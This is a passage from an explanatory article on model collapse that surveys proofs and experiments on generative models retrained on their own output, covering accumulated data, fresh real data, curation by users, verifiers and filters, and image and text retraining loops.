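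The results for molecules were similar, but those for faces were weaker. Image models trained only on their predecessors' pictures ended up producing essentially one face. With accumulation, the error still rose slowly over the generations.

The pictures still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared, as drift predicts for rare variants. Gonzalo Martínez and colleagues had earlier seen rapid decline even with accumulation, using a different kind of model and a much smaller dataset. A bounded error in linear regression therefore does not guarantee a bounded error in every neural network.

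### How much real data a loop needs

The share of real data keeps falling in these accumulating loops, but other proofs cover loops where it stays fixed. Suppose a model estimates an average, and half of each training set is real and half comes from the previous model. An error in the previous model then carries over at half its size. Old errors therefore shrink with each generation, although each new sample adds a little error.

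Bertrand and colleagues prove this kind of stability for a much wider class of models, including diffusion models, which many image generators use. Each round trains on the original data plus fresh output from the latest model. The proof shows that the loop stays close to the best available model, but it applies only if the first model is already good and the real share of the data is large enough. Barzilai and Shamir (2025) point out in *When Models Don't Collapse* that the proof requires most of the training data to be real. In Bertrand and colleagues' experiment with faces, an even mix of real and synthetic pictures gave about the same quality as real pictures alone.

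Much less real data can be enough to prevent total collapse. Jangjoo and colleagues (*Physical Review Letters*, 2026) show that in some exponential-family models, a single outside data point per round is enough, however much synthetic data surrounds it. As the synthetic sample grows, the outside point has less influence on each round, but the random error in each round shrinks in proportion, so the two stay in balance.

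Avoiding collapse in this sense doesn't make the model accurate. For a bell curve with known standard deviation σ, their formula implies a long-run squared error of σ²/(2m) in the estimated centre, where m is the number of real points per round. With one real point per round, the estimate is only about as good as the average of two real points, even if the model also trains on millions of synthetic ones. Each round discards the earlier real points, so evidence from real data doesn't accumulate.

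According to a King's College London press release, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), one point could be enough "in all cases". The paper's claim is more cautious, because the effect depends on the model and the source of the outside data. The researchers found similar behaviour in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, but have not yet tested large language models.

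A prior can also stabilise a loop. In models where it does, the long-run distribution of the parameters is the square of the prior, which exaggerates whatever the prior favoured. Griffiths and Kalish's learners also exaggerated the prior's preferences when they always adopted the most probable language. Marsili told his own institute, the physics centre ICTP in Trieste, that the method could help describe how culture passes between generations.

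New real data can do more than prevent collapse if the loop also keeps the old data. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, study a loop that adds both real and synthetic data in every round, keeps all of it, and never needs to tell the two apart. Let r be the real share of each new batch, and suppose that with only real data the model's error would fall as 1/N^k, where N is the number of examples. Then

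error after t rounds ≤ constant × t^(−min(k, r))

apart from a logarithmic factor when k and r are equal. For estimating an average, k is 1/2. If more than half of each batch is real, the loop therefore learns at the same rate as it would from real data alone, and halving the error bound takes four times as many rounds. If a quarter is real, it takes 16 times as many, and if a tenth is real, about 1,000 times as many. Experiments with image generators and language models agreed with the predicted pattern.

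Turgeman and Tirer found the exact condition for the fitted bell curve to converge to the true one. Each round has a product: the real share of the new batch, r, times the batch's share of the whole dataset. The curve converges if and only if the sum of these products grows without limit. With equal batches, the batch in round t is about 1/t of the dataset, so the products are roughly r/t. Their sum grows without limit for any constant r above zero, and even if r falls as slowly as 1/log t, but not if r falls as fast as 1/√t. Learning slows down once more than half of each batch is synthetic, which is also the threshold for an average in Wang and colleagues' formula.

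### Where keeping the data is not enough

Barzilai and Shamir asked how far the stability seen under accumulation extends beyond regression and bell curves. They studied maximum likelihood in general, in a loop that starts with n real examples and adds n synthetic ones per generation. If the probabilities a model assigns change smoothly with its parameters, its error stays about as small as that of a model trained on n real examples, even as the share of real data approaches zero. For this to hold, n has to grow with the number of generations, but only as a power of its logarithm. Barzilai and Shamir believe that neural networks mostly meet the smoothness conditions, at least approximately.

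Without smoothness, accumulation can fail almost at once. In Barzilai and Shamir's example, the real data is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the first model is nearly perfect. It generates n numbers, each with a tiny probability, about 1/(4n), of falling between 2 and 3. The chance that at least one does so does not shrink toward zero as n grows. The family of models also includes curves with an extremely narrow spike, and when a stray number appears, a curve with its spike there has the highest likelihood. The second model is then badly wrong, although all the real data is still in its training set. Barzilai and Shamir acknowledge that the example is artificial, but it disproves the general claim that keeping the data always prevents collapse.

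In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) reach the gloomier conclusion that mixing in real data doesn't prevent collapse unless the synthetic share falls to zero. They count as synthetic any training data whose distribution differs from the real one, and the difference doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. For example, if 10 per cent of the data comes from a source whose average is off by 1, the pooled average is off by 0.1 no matter how much data there is. Collapse is generally worse in larger models when the synthetic and real distributions differ greatly.

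This is consistent with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result. In their loop, synthetic data is wrong only because earlier models learned from finite samples, so a larger sample per generation makes it more accurate. They also ask whether the error grows forever, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether it ever falls to the level that real data alone would allow. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the error will probably stay bounded when data accumulates, although some of the proofs require that synthetic data not grow too fast. But a developer who hopes a bigger dataset will produce a better model still has reason to worry about a bounded error that won't go away.

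Most of the other disagreements also come down to assumptions:

| Proof | Models | Training data in each round | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Linear regression | All earlier data plus new synthetic labels | Error grows without limit |
| Bertrand and colleagues | Smooth models, starting near the best one | Original real data plus the latest output | The loop moves away from the best model |
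| Dohmatob and colleagues | Regression, in a single round | Real data plus data from a flawed source | Error stays above the level for real data |
| Barzilai and Shamir | Maximum likelihood in general | All earlier data plus new output | The model ends up far from the truth |
| Jangjoo and colleagues | Exponential families | New output plus a few outside points | Outputs lose their variety |
| Wang and colleagues | Any model that learns reliably from real data | All earlier data plus new output and new real data | Error does not fall to zero |
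| Turgeman and Tirer | Bell curves | All earlier data plus new output, with or without new real data | Error does not fall to zero |

### Loops of several models

Models also train on one another's output. For example, the developers of Phi-3, a small language model, relied heavily on text from larger models. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, treat such models as a network, with weighted arrows for the synthetic data that each takes from the others. Retraining can magnify or shrink errors in this data, and errors can return to the model they came from. Suppose two models take all their synthetic data from each other. If one doubles the errors it receives, the pair is still stable as long as the other reduces them to less than half.

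Models that train on each other's output also become more alike. When each has its own real data, this training pulls it away from what that data supports. The similarity could matter later for selection, because a filter that chooses among several models' outputs has less variety to choose from if the models agree.

Some models in a network can collapse while others do not, depending on the pattern of connections between them. In one example from *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), the theory predicts that three of the connected models collapse and another does not.

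### Keeping everything selects nothing

Accumulation keeps every document, good or bad, so the selection term in the Price equation is zero. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' formula, the error under accumulation starts at B, rises to 1.25 times B in the second generation and 1.36 times B in the third, and never falls below B. A model's unfiltered output depends only on its training data and on chance, so it can't carry information about the world that the training data lacked.

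The loops that Wang and colleagues describe improve only because new real data keeps arriving, and if that data has a fixed bias, the loop converges to the biased distribution. If 30 per cent of the real documents on a subject repeat a false claim, the share of the models' documents on that subject that repeat it will approach 30 per cent, and more data of the same kind will only bring it closer. Wang and colleagues prove that the loop can recover if the bias in the real data shrinks over time, but somebody outside the loop has to notice the bias and correct it.

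## Proofs about loops with a filter: the model moves towards what the filter accepts

The outcome of a loop with a filter depends on what the filter accepts and how much information it has, as well as on sample sizes and how old data is treated. The easiest case to analyse is a crowd of users who keep the pictures they like.

### Users who keep their favourites

Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures for each prompt, and the user enlarges the best one. The public dataset JourneyDB consists of these enlarged pictures, so a model that trains on it learns only from pictures that users chose. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens if each generation of a model trains on the chosen outputs of the previous generation.

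In their model, a user compares K outputs. Each output x has a reward r(x), which measures how much users like it, and the user picks x with probability

e^r(x) / (sum of e^r over all K outputs)

An output with an e^r of 4 is therefore four times as likely to win as a rival with an e^r of 1. The next model reproduces the distribution of winners exactly, which in practice would take unlimited data and a very flexible model. As K grows, the result approaches

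new share of x = old share of x × e^r(x) / (average e^r)

Suppose a model has only three outputs, with equal shares and e^r values of 1, 2 and 4:

| Round | Share with e^r = 1 | Share with e^r = 2 | Share with e^r = 4 | Average e^r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.33 |
| 1 | 14% | 29% | 57% | 3.00 |
| 2 | 5% | 19% | 76% | 3.48 |
| 3 | 1% | 11% | 88% | 3.74 |

This formula is the discrete-time replicator equation, which evolutionary theorists use to model types that reproduce at different rates, with fitness in place of e^r. In this idealised loop, curation is therefore mathematically a form of selection.

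The Price equation gives the same numbers. Its selection term here is the variance of e^r divided by the average of e^r, which is 1.56 / 2.33 = 0.67 in the first round and 0.26 in the third. The copying term is zero because the new model reproduces the winners perfectly. Improvement slows as the outputs become more alike, and it stops when they all have the same reward.

Real users choose among a few options. For any K, Ferbach and colleagues prove that

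rise in average e^r ≥ (K − 1)/K × variance of e^r / highest e^r

With K = 1, the user has no choice, so the guaranteed rise is zero. With K = 2, the average in the example rises by 0.31 in the first round instead of 0.67. A small K also limits how fast an output can spread, since its share can grow by at most a factor of K in one round.

If the loop trains only on winners, it converges to the highest-reward outputs among those the first model could produce. An output that starts with a share of zero stays at zero, however much users would have liked it. Outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions, so two with initial shares of 30 and 10 per cent end at 75 and 25 per cent. Only this diversity among equally liked outputs survives, and in a loop with finite samples, drift would gradually reduce it too.

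Repeated curation has the same effect as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), even if nobody writes down a reward or intends to train anything. In RLHF, a developer trains a model to increase a reward estimated from people's ratings, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Ferbach and colleagues show that t rounds of curation, with many options per choice, give the same distribution as RLHF with a penalty weight of 1/t. After ten rounds, the penalty weight is a tenth of what it was after one.

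### What real data changes

Adding real data restores some of what the users removed. If half of each training set in the example comes from the original, equal distribution, the shares settle at about 20, 26 and 54 per cent. The average e^r settles at 2.89, above the starting value of 2.33 but below the maximum of 4.

Ferbach and colleagues prove in general that the average e^r in such a mixed loop stays above its starting value. They also bound how far the model can move from the real distribution if the curated share of the data is below 1/K, or a quarter for four options. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the example settles down with half its data curated and K unlimited.

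However, the mixed loop no longer settles on the real distribution unless users like everything in that distribution equally. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the model is meant to produce what users prefer or to match the real data.

They tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round a model generated 50,000 pictures and a filter kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's estimate that the picture showed an aeroplane, the model produced almost nothing but aeroplanes within ten rounds. In a second test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the answer was. The ten classes still became more and more unequal. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so those classes spread even though nobody had chosen to favour them. When two thirds of the training data was real, the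 classes stayed roughly equal, while the reward rose and then levelled off.

### When a verifier catches enough errors

In these proofs, a high reward means only that users like an output. A verifier is supposed to check correctness instead, but real verifiers accept some wrong outputs and reject some correct ones.

Yunzhen Feng and co-authors (ICLR 2025) found a sharp threshold for how good a verifier has to be. They studied a model that sorts examples into two classes and learns from synthetic labels, some of which are wrong at random. According to Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, the model switches from complete failure to perfect accuracy at the threshold.

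A short calculation shows why the change is so abrupt. Suppose that a generator gets 700 of 1,000 labels wrong, and that a verifier keeps 90 per cent of the right labels and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. The filtered set then has 270 right labels and 210 wrong ones. Since the errors are random and in the minority, a model with enough such data can learn the correct rule. If the verifier keeps 40 per cent of the wrong labels instead, 280 of them get through and outnumber the right ones. More data now makes the model more reliably wrong. The right labels stay in the majority if

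share wrong × chance of keeping a wrong label < share right × chance of keeping a right label

A good generator can therefore make up for a poor verifier. With plenty of data, a verifier that accepts labels at random is enough if only 40 per cent of the labels are wrong to begin with.

Feng and co-authors also ran tests on two practical tasks. One was computing the eigenvalues of matrices, which has one right answer. The other was using Llama-2, a language model from Meta, to summarise news articles, each of which has many acceptable summaries. The filter for the summaries measured how closely each one matched a reference summary. It therefore used far more information than a verifier would have in ordinary use, where there is no reference summary.

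Yi and colleagues object that treating label errors as random misses much of what goes wrong in a real generator, whose mistakes follow from what it has learned. If a model always gets the same kind of question wrong, those errors don't cancel out, even if most of its labels are right.

### Converging to the verifier's opinion

Yi and colleagues therefore studied a loop in which the errors come from the model itself and the verifier also makes errors. The task is again linear regression. The verifier has its own estimate of the correct weights, which they call its "knowledge center". It compares each synthetic example's label with the one its own weights predict, and accepts the example if the difference is within a tolerance. It can only accept or reject examples, and each new model trains only on the accepted ones.

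These answers are enough to pull the model towards the verifier. Suppose the model's labels for some input scatter evenly around 7, while the verifier's own estimate is 11 and it accepts anything from 7 to 15. It rejects the half of the labels that lie below 7, so the accepted ones average more than 7, and the next model's labels are higher on average. The model never receives the number 11, but it gets information about it because the rejections depend on it.

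After one round, the model's error has three sources. The first is random error from the synthetic sample, which shrinks as the number of accepted examples grows. The second is random error from the original real sample, since a different sample would have produced a different first model. Filtering reduces this error because the verifier pulls all the possible first models towards the same point. The third is the verifier's bias, which filtering adds. A round of filtering helps when it reduces random error by more than the bias it adds.

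Over many rounds, the balance shifts. Yi and colleagues prove that there is a number ρ between 0 and 1 such that, apart from sampling noise,

distance from the verifier's center after k rounds ≤ ρ^k × starting distance

If the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the noise also disappears and the model converges to the verifier's center, whether or not that center is correct. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster, but to the same point.

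The bias determines which of three outcomes follows. Suppose the true value is 10, the first model estimates 7, and each round halves the distance between the model's estimate and the verifier's center.

| Verifier's center | Estimates, starting from the first model | Error at the start | Error in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (unbiased) | 7, 8.5, 9.25, 9.63, ... | 3 | 0 |
| 11 (mildly biased) | 7, 9, 10, 10.5, ... | 3 | 1 |
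| 15 (strongly biased) | 7, 11, 13, 14, ... | 3 | 5 |

With a mildly biased verifier, the estimate in this example is exact after two rounds and then gets worse, though it stays better than the first model's. With a strongly biased verifier, the first round still cuts the error from 3 to 1, so an early gain is weak evidence that a verifier is good enough to use repeatedly. The outcome also depends on the starting point, since a first model that was off by only 0.5 would end up worse with the mildly biased verifier than without it.

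Even with a perfect verifier, the loop needs many rounds, because the accepted data is still the model's own output. Without a verifier, nothing pulls the model in any direction.

### Digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues tested these predictions on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a small image generator on 500 real pictures and then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. The verifier was a network trained to tell real digits from synthetic ones, and it kept the most realistic tenth of the pictures of each digit. The loop with the best verifier improved quickly and then levelled off, while the unfiltered loop deteriorated badly.

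Picture quality in such tests is usually measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when generated pictures are more like real ones. The best filtered model reached 21.2 after 40 rounds, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on 60,000 real pictures. A score of 21.2 is impressive for a generator that began with 500 pictures, but its verifier had trained on all 60,000, so the real data still entered the loop through the filter instead of the training set. With verifiers trained on fewer real pictures, the generator stopped improving earlier or got worse.

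The text experiment used SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters, and a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. The model first trained on an eighth of the articles. In each of 15 rounds it then summarised all the training articles, and the filter kept the eighth of the summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones. Scores on unseen articles rose for several rounds and then levelled off. Without the filter, scores stayed roughly where they had started, so the filter improved the model, but there was no collapse for it to prevent. As in Feng and co-authors' test, the filter used human answers.

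Both the proof and the digit test are also set up to preserve variety. The proof requires the same number of accepted examples for each independent direction in the data, and the digit filter selected examples separately for each digit. Otherwise the digits that the generator draws most easily would have come to dominate, much as some classes did in Ferbach and colleagues' test with classifier confidence. A developer who adds a verifier without balancing its selections doesn't get this protection.

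### Text that mirrors and text that meets a standard

Yi and colleagues acknowledge that natural language may have no single true model for a loop to approach. Riis avoids the problem by measuring how much structure the public text retains, whether or not the text is true.

A model trained on the repeating sequence 00110011 that sees only the last symbol learns that 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next, whatever that symbol was, so it generates random bits. A model that sees the last two symbols can continue the sequence perfectly. Riis calls text shallow, relative to a given length of memory, if a longer memory would not help predict it, and deep if it would.

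Suppose that models with a short memory read and write a shared body of text. Some of them plan several words ahead, but nobody applies any standard of quality to what they publish. Riis calls this descriptive publication. The first half of Theorem 2 states that the text can then settle only in a shallow state, where planning ahead brings no benefit because the structure that made it useful is gone. This loss comes from copying with too short a memory, so it is a form of biased transformation. It is not drift, because it occurs even if the amount of text is unlimited.

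Under normative publication, text has to meet a standard, such as being a valid proof or passing a test. By the second half of the theorem, if the standard requires structure that no short-memory model could produce, the text remains deep when it settles. Riis measures depth as the number of extra bits needed to describe a block of text if one assumes that a short-memory model wrote it. With s different symbols and planners that look L steps further than the others, the depth is at most L × log₂ s. For 00110011 it is 1 bit per three-symbol block, which is the maximum for two symbols and one extra step.

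A simulation with five symbols compares the two kinds of publication over 40 generations. The depth fell below 0.00001 bits under descriptive publication and settled at 2.57 bits, out of a possible 4.64, under normative publication. A heading on the main figure gives 0.109 for the normative run, but the caption and the appendix both give 2.57.

The simulation is weaker evidence for filtering than it may seem. In the normative run, 80 per cent of each generation's text came from a fixed pattern that Riis had generated separately, not from model output selected by a filter. The run shows that text stays deep if someone keeps supplying deep text, which is closer to adding fresh real data than to curation. The theorem is similarly limited, because it assumes a standard that requires deep structure and concludes that the structure persists, but doesn't show how short-memory models would produce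 anything that met the standard. The result about descriptive publication doesn't depend on such an assumption.

The theorem also applies only to gradual standards, under which text that falls just short still has some chance of publication. With a hard cut-off, a tiny change in the models can change which text is selected, and the public text may then change abruptly.

Riis also repeated the Conan Doyle experiment with a filter that favoured words from which the model could continue for at least five more steps without falling back on a shorter context. The filter did not reward variety. With it, the model could write for longer from contexts it knew, but its text became more repetitive.

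### How later models inherit the filter

A model can learn a filter's preferences from the filtered text alone. Riis's Theorem 3 states that a model trained to predict the next word of published text will learn the word probabilities of that text, or the closest match that its design allows. Suppose a model continues a sentence in two ways equally often, and a filter accepts 90 per cent of the first version and 30 per cent of the second. The first version then makes up 75 per cent of the published continuations, and the next model will produce it 75 per cent of the time even with no filter. If the same filter is applied to that model's output, the first version's published share rises to 90 per cent. This is the same multiplication as in Ferbach and colleagues' formula, with the chance of acceptance in place of e^r.

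Text that the filter rejects is missing from the data used to train later models. This may not matter to a learner who only needs to reproduce finished work, such as a polished explanation or a program that passes its tests. But Riis points out that failed attempts can help someone learn to debug a program or search for a proof. A filter that passes only successful proofs could make later models better at writing out proofs of familiar kinds and worse at finding new ones. The theorem does not establish how large this effect would be.

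### A model that checks itself

In most of these results the filter has information that the model lacks, such as users' tastes, a larger set of real pictures or a human-written summary. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a filter with no outside information. The model scores its own outputs by its confidence in them, and only those that pass go into the next training set. The paper proves that recursive training without enough real data makes errors grow exponentially, but that self-verification can prevent collapse even when all the training data is synthetic.

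Preventing collapse is a more modest achievement than learning something new. Filtering by confidence improves the data only to the extent that confident answers are more likely to be right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and keeps the 50 answers with the highest confidence. If 45 of those are right, the accuracy of its training data rises from 60 to 90 per cent. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, about 30 of the 50 are right, and the accuracy stays at about 60 per cent. If confidence is highest for the wrong answers, the filter makes the data worse.

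A self-check can therefore help a model make better use of what it has already learned. It can't correct a mistake that the model makes confidently, because the mistake and the confidence come from the same training. Correcting such a mistake requires outside evidence, even if it is only a yes or no from a more accurate verifier.

### Filters that see only part of the data

Outside information can also make things worse if it covers too little. A hospital that generates synthetic medical records may check them against its own patients' records because privacy rules prevent it from seeing any others. Its filter would tend to reject accurate records of conditions that are rare at that hospital. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a filter can be worse than no filter.

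Their proof uses the bell curve under accumulation, which preserves nearly all the variance without a filter. In each round, the filter keeps the new numbers closest to a fixed target and adds them to the collection. The curve's center moves to the target and its variance shrinks towards zero, even though the collection still contains all the original data.

Accumulation fails here because the filter makes every new batch less varied than the collection it joins. Without a filter, each batch is about as varied as the collection, so the original data can become a small share of the total with little harm. Suppose the target is already at the center of the curve and the filter keeps the half of each batch closest to it. A kept batch then has about 14 per cent of the current variance. If all batches are equally large, and we ignore sampling error, the collection keeps 57 per cent of its original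 variance after one round, 14 per cent after ten and 2 per cent after a hundred.

Qiao and colleagues prove this pattern in general. The variance falls at least as fast as a constant times t^(−ψ), where t is the number of rounds and ψ is a positive number that depends on the filter. In the example, ψ is about 0.86, and a developer who notices the loss after ten rounds has already lost most of the variety.

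They then tested several filters on image generators. They divided real pictures unevenly among ten parties, so each party's filter had a skewed set of reference pictures. In each round, the filters kept a quarter of the generated pictures. The table gives the FID after ten rounds, where lower is better.

| How the filter chose pictures | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 106 | 95 | 96 |
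| Closest to the centers of groups of similar generated pictures | 102 | 89 | 87 |
| Closest to the average reference picture | 116 | 111 | 87 |
| Best match to the variation in the reference pictures | 115 | 131 | 92 |
| Scores from all ten parties combined | 71 | 65 | 69 |
| Closeness to a pooled average of all ten parties' data | 85 | 69 | 75 |

On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, two collections of varied objects, the filters that relied on one party's reference pictures did worse than random choice. When each party instead had a representative sample, filtering slowed the decline. On CelebA, which contains only faces, filtering helped even with a skewed reference set. Qiao and colleagues suggest that this is because all faces share a basic structure, which a filter can learn from an unrepresentative sample.

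The damage was not always a loss of diversity. On STL-10, both filters that did worse than random choice scored slightly better than it on a separate measure of diversity, so their high FID must reflect other faults too. The image tests also differ from the proof in that the generators trained on a collection without the original real pictures. The tests therefore show that a narrow filter can do worse than random choice, but not that it would do so in a loop that keeps its real data.

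The last two rows of the table show Qiao and colleagues' remedy. The parties build a shared reference without exchanging their raw data, and the filter uses that instead of any one party's pictures. This gave the best FID on all three collections. The remedy works by giving the filter a broader reference, so it depends on the parties' data together covering the whole range. If most parties lack the same kind of case, or if someone has tampered with their data, the shared filter will spread the majority's bias to everyone.

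## Retraining experiments on open-ended text and images

A proof about filters can assume a right answer or a fixed reward, but articles, stories and pictures have many acceptable versions, so filtering them requires a proxy for quality. Retraining experiments show what happens in practice when models train on such material, though the best-known one used no filter.

### The experiment that made collapse famous

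In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024; preprint 2023), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125M, a 125-million-parameter language model from Meta, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. The continuations formed a synthetic dataset as large as the original. The researchers trained the next model on this dataset, had it generate another, and repeated the process.

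The researchers measured each model's perplexity on real articles, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. A model with a perplexity of 34 predicts about as well as if it were guessing each token from 34 equally likely options. Fine-tuning on the real articles cut the average perplexity from 115 to 34.

They then ran two versions of the loop. In one, later generations trained for five epochs (passes through the data) without any of the original training text. They describe these models as "losing some performance, from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which is hard to interpret because a rise from 20 to 28 doesn't fit a starting value of 34. Schaeffer and colleagues read the preprint's curves as showing that perplexity rose, partly recovered, and levelled off 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's. In the other version, each generation trained for ten epochs and also received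 a random tenth of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. Because the number of epochs also changed, this comparison can't isolate the effect of the original data.

The text became much stranger than these averages suggest. Given a prompt about the builders of medieval church towers, the first model wrote about church architecture, with some muddled dates, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Later models generated more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also more text that it would almost never have produced. Repeated training on model output was reducing variety and adding errors at the same time. Penalizing repeated phrases did not help, and perplexity doubled.

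Chance alone doesn't explain the narrowing, because the models generated text with beam search. This method tracks several possible continuations and keeps the most probable ones, a biased transformation that favours likely text in every generation. Human text still influenced the loop that ran without original training data, because the prompts came from the original articles.

Critics have mostly objected that the experiments replace old data. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that developers' datasets have grown instead. Meta, for example, trained its first three versions of Llama on 1.4, 2 and 15 trillion tokens. They also argue that the OPT-125M results don't show collapse under three of their eight definitions, including error that grows without bound. The results do meet the definition about outputs the real data would never contain. Schaeffer and colleagues still expect rare material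 to disappear from real training data, though they don't know how quickly.

The two sides of the debate over model collapse are closer than the headlines suggest. Shumailov and colleagues blamed "indiscriminate" training on model output, and recommended keeping the original data and continuing to collect human text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the old data when they retrained models on children's stories, and performance held steady. Neither experiment tested filtering the model output.

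### Better pictures, less variety

Many image generators have a setting that makes pictures look more realistic but less varied. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, examined what such settings do over many generations of retraining. They call using such settings "cherry-picking" in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

"Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD" compared retraining loops that used only synthetic pictures, loops that also kept a fixed set of real pictures, and loops that also received new real pictures in each generation. It tracked precision, which measures how realistic the generated pictures are, and recall, which measures how much of the real pictures' variety they cover. Without enough new real pictures in each generation, precision or recall gradually fell.

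SciTechDaily reported that cherry-picking preserved quality for more generations, but variety declined even more steeply. A developer who checked only whether the pictures looked good could miss this loss. This early result agrees with Ferbach and colleagues' proof that a model repeatedly retrained on users' favourites among its outputs converges to the outputs with the highest reward.

The setting is strictly a biased transformation rather than a filter, because it changed what the generator produced and nobody rejected any pictures. A person who generates many pictures and posts only the most realistic could end up with a similar training set. But a filter doesn't have to favour typical outputs, and one that favours something else may reduce variety less.

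### Image settings as a breeder's choice

*Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* repeatedly fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5, which makes pictures from text prompts, on its own output. The four starting datasets contained Pokémon characters, illustrations, butterflies and celebrities' faces. Each round started from the original model, so changes passed from one round to the next only through the generated pictures.

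The researchers varied the learning rate, the number of pictures, the length of the prompts and several other settings. Pictures deteriorated in every case, usually from the third round. Even when 90 per cent of each training set was real, the error score (FID) roughly doubled within six rounds. Neither accumulating all the earlier pictures nor switching to a larger model, Stable Diffusion XL, prevented the decline.

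Guidance had the largest effect. To follow a prompt more closely, the generator compares its prediction with the prompt to its prediction without it, and exaggerates the difference:

prediction used = prediction without prompt + scale × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

A scale of 7.5 is common because it makes attractive pictures, but over several rounds it produced garish colours and repeated patterns. A scale of 1 produced blur. Picture quality held up longest at a scale of about 2.5 for the drawn datasets and 1.5 for the photographs. The setting that gives the best-looking pictures in the first round can therefore be a poor choice for making training data.

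This may explain why real data and accumulation helped so little. The stability proofs for accumulation mostly concern random errors, whereas guidance pushes in the same direction every round.

To model the loop, *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* borrows an equation that animal breeders use. Suppose a farmer breeds only from the cows that give the most milk. The next generation improves by

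change in mean = h² × (mean of selected animals − mean of all animals)

Here h² is heritability, the share of the variance that offspring inherit. In the image loop, the trait is the amount of fine detail in a picture, and guidance corresponds to the farmer's selection.

In the long run, such a loop behaves differently from one with drift alone. Let v be the fraction of the trait's variance that remains after selection, and let σ² be the variance that arises anew in each round and isn't inherited. The total variance then settles where

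total variance = v × total variance + σ², so total variance = σ² / (1 − v)

Heritability settles at v. If the selected items lie i standard deviations above the mean, the mean moves in every round by

i × v × σ / √(1 − v)

So variety does not disappear, but the average picture keeps changing. If a breeder keeps the top 5 per cent, i is about 2.06 and v about 0.14, so the mean moves by 0.31σ per round, compared with 0.36σ if the breeder keeps the top half. Strict selection gives a bigger gain at first, when there is plenty of inherited variation, but milder selection is faster in the long run because it uses up less of that variation.

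With suitable cut-offs, the breeding model matched the measured change in detail over six rounds. The researchers represented a guidance scale of 7.5 as keeping the top 5 per cent and a scale of 1 as keeping the lowest 30 per cent. But those percentages do not follow from how guidance works, and the generator discarded no pictures. Mesoudi's simulations of culture showed that selection and biased transformation can produce the same trend, so the good fit shows that a breeding model can describe the loop but does not establish that the loop contains selection.

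The analogy suggested a remedy. The researchers removed the prompt at random from a fifth of the training examples, which they compare to mutation, and gradually reduced guidance while generating each image. This slowed the deterioration on all four datasets compared with the usual guidance scale of 7.5.

### How the human data changes the result

The starting text also affects how badly an unfiltered loop decays. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) ran loops for 20 generations on posts from Twitter and Reddit and on Wikipedia paragraphs, using four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Each model trained on 4,000 items sampled from a pool that kept all earlier text. After each generation, the pool gained 4,000 more items, some from the model and the rest from people.

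On the larger of two Twitter datasets, quality and diversity barely changed when one in 16 new items was synthetic. They fell more at one in eight and one in four, but the losses levelled off once half of the new items were synthetic. Both fell considerably on one Reddit collection but only a little on another. On Wikipedia, intermediate shares of synthetic text did the most damage, possibly because of how the models' biases interacted with the human text.

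To find out why results differ between datasets, Kovač and colleagues divided four datasets into 800 clusters of similar texts and ran two loops on each cluster. Clusters with more varied wording tended to lose more quality and diversity. Clusters with better writing lost less of both, and clusters covering a wider range of subjects lost less quality. The link with wording may arise because varied text contains more rare words, which a loop can lose. These findings are correlations, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged the quality.

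The losses also stayed largely within each source. When the same models trained on Twitter, Reddit and Wikipedia together, 18 of the 21 significant links were between a source's human text and generated text of the same kind. A decline on one social network therefore does not necessarily make a model's encyclopedia articles worse.

Kovač and colleagues also found that political opinions shifted when they ran retraining loops on tweets by US senators, using five mixtures that ranged from entirely left-wing to entirely right-wing. Strongly partisan mixtures became more moderate. A moderately left-wing mixture moved further left, and a moderately right-wing one ended up slightly left-wing.

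A single pull towards a point just left of neutral could produce all of these results. Suppose scores run from −10 (left) to +10 (right), and a loop moves each score halfway towards −1. Then −8 becomes −4.5 and +8 becomes +3.5, so both extremes soften. But −0.5 becomes −0.75, which is further left, and +0.5 becomes −0.25, which crosses from right to left. Griffiths and Kalish's learners moved towards their prior in much the same way. No filter preferred these opinions, so the shift is evidence of biased transformation. The result may not generalise beyond American politics, and the judge that scored the tweets was also a language model.

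### A quality filter against a random one

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, compared filtering text by quality with filtering it at random. This is the right test of the analogy with cultural evolution because both filters discard the same amount of text, so the comparison isolates the effect of selection.

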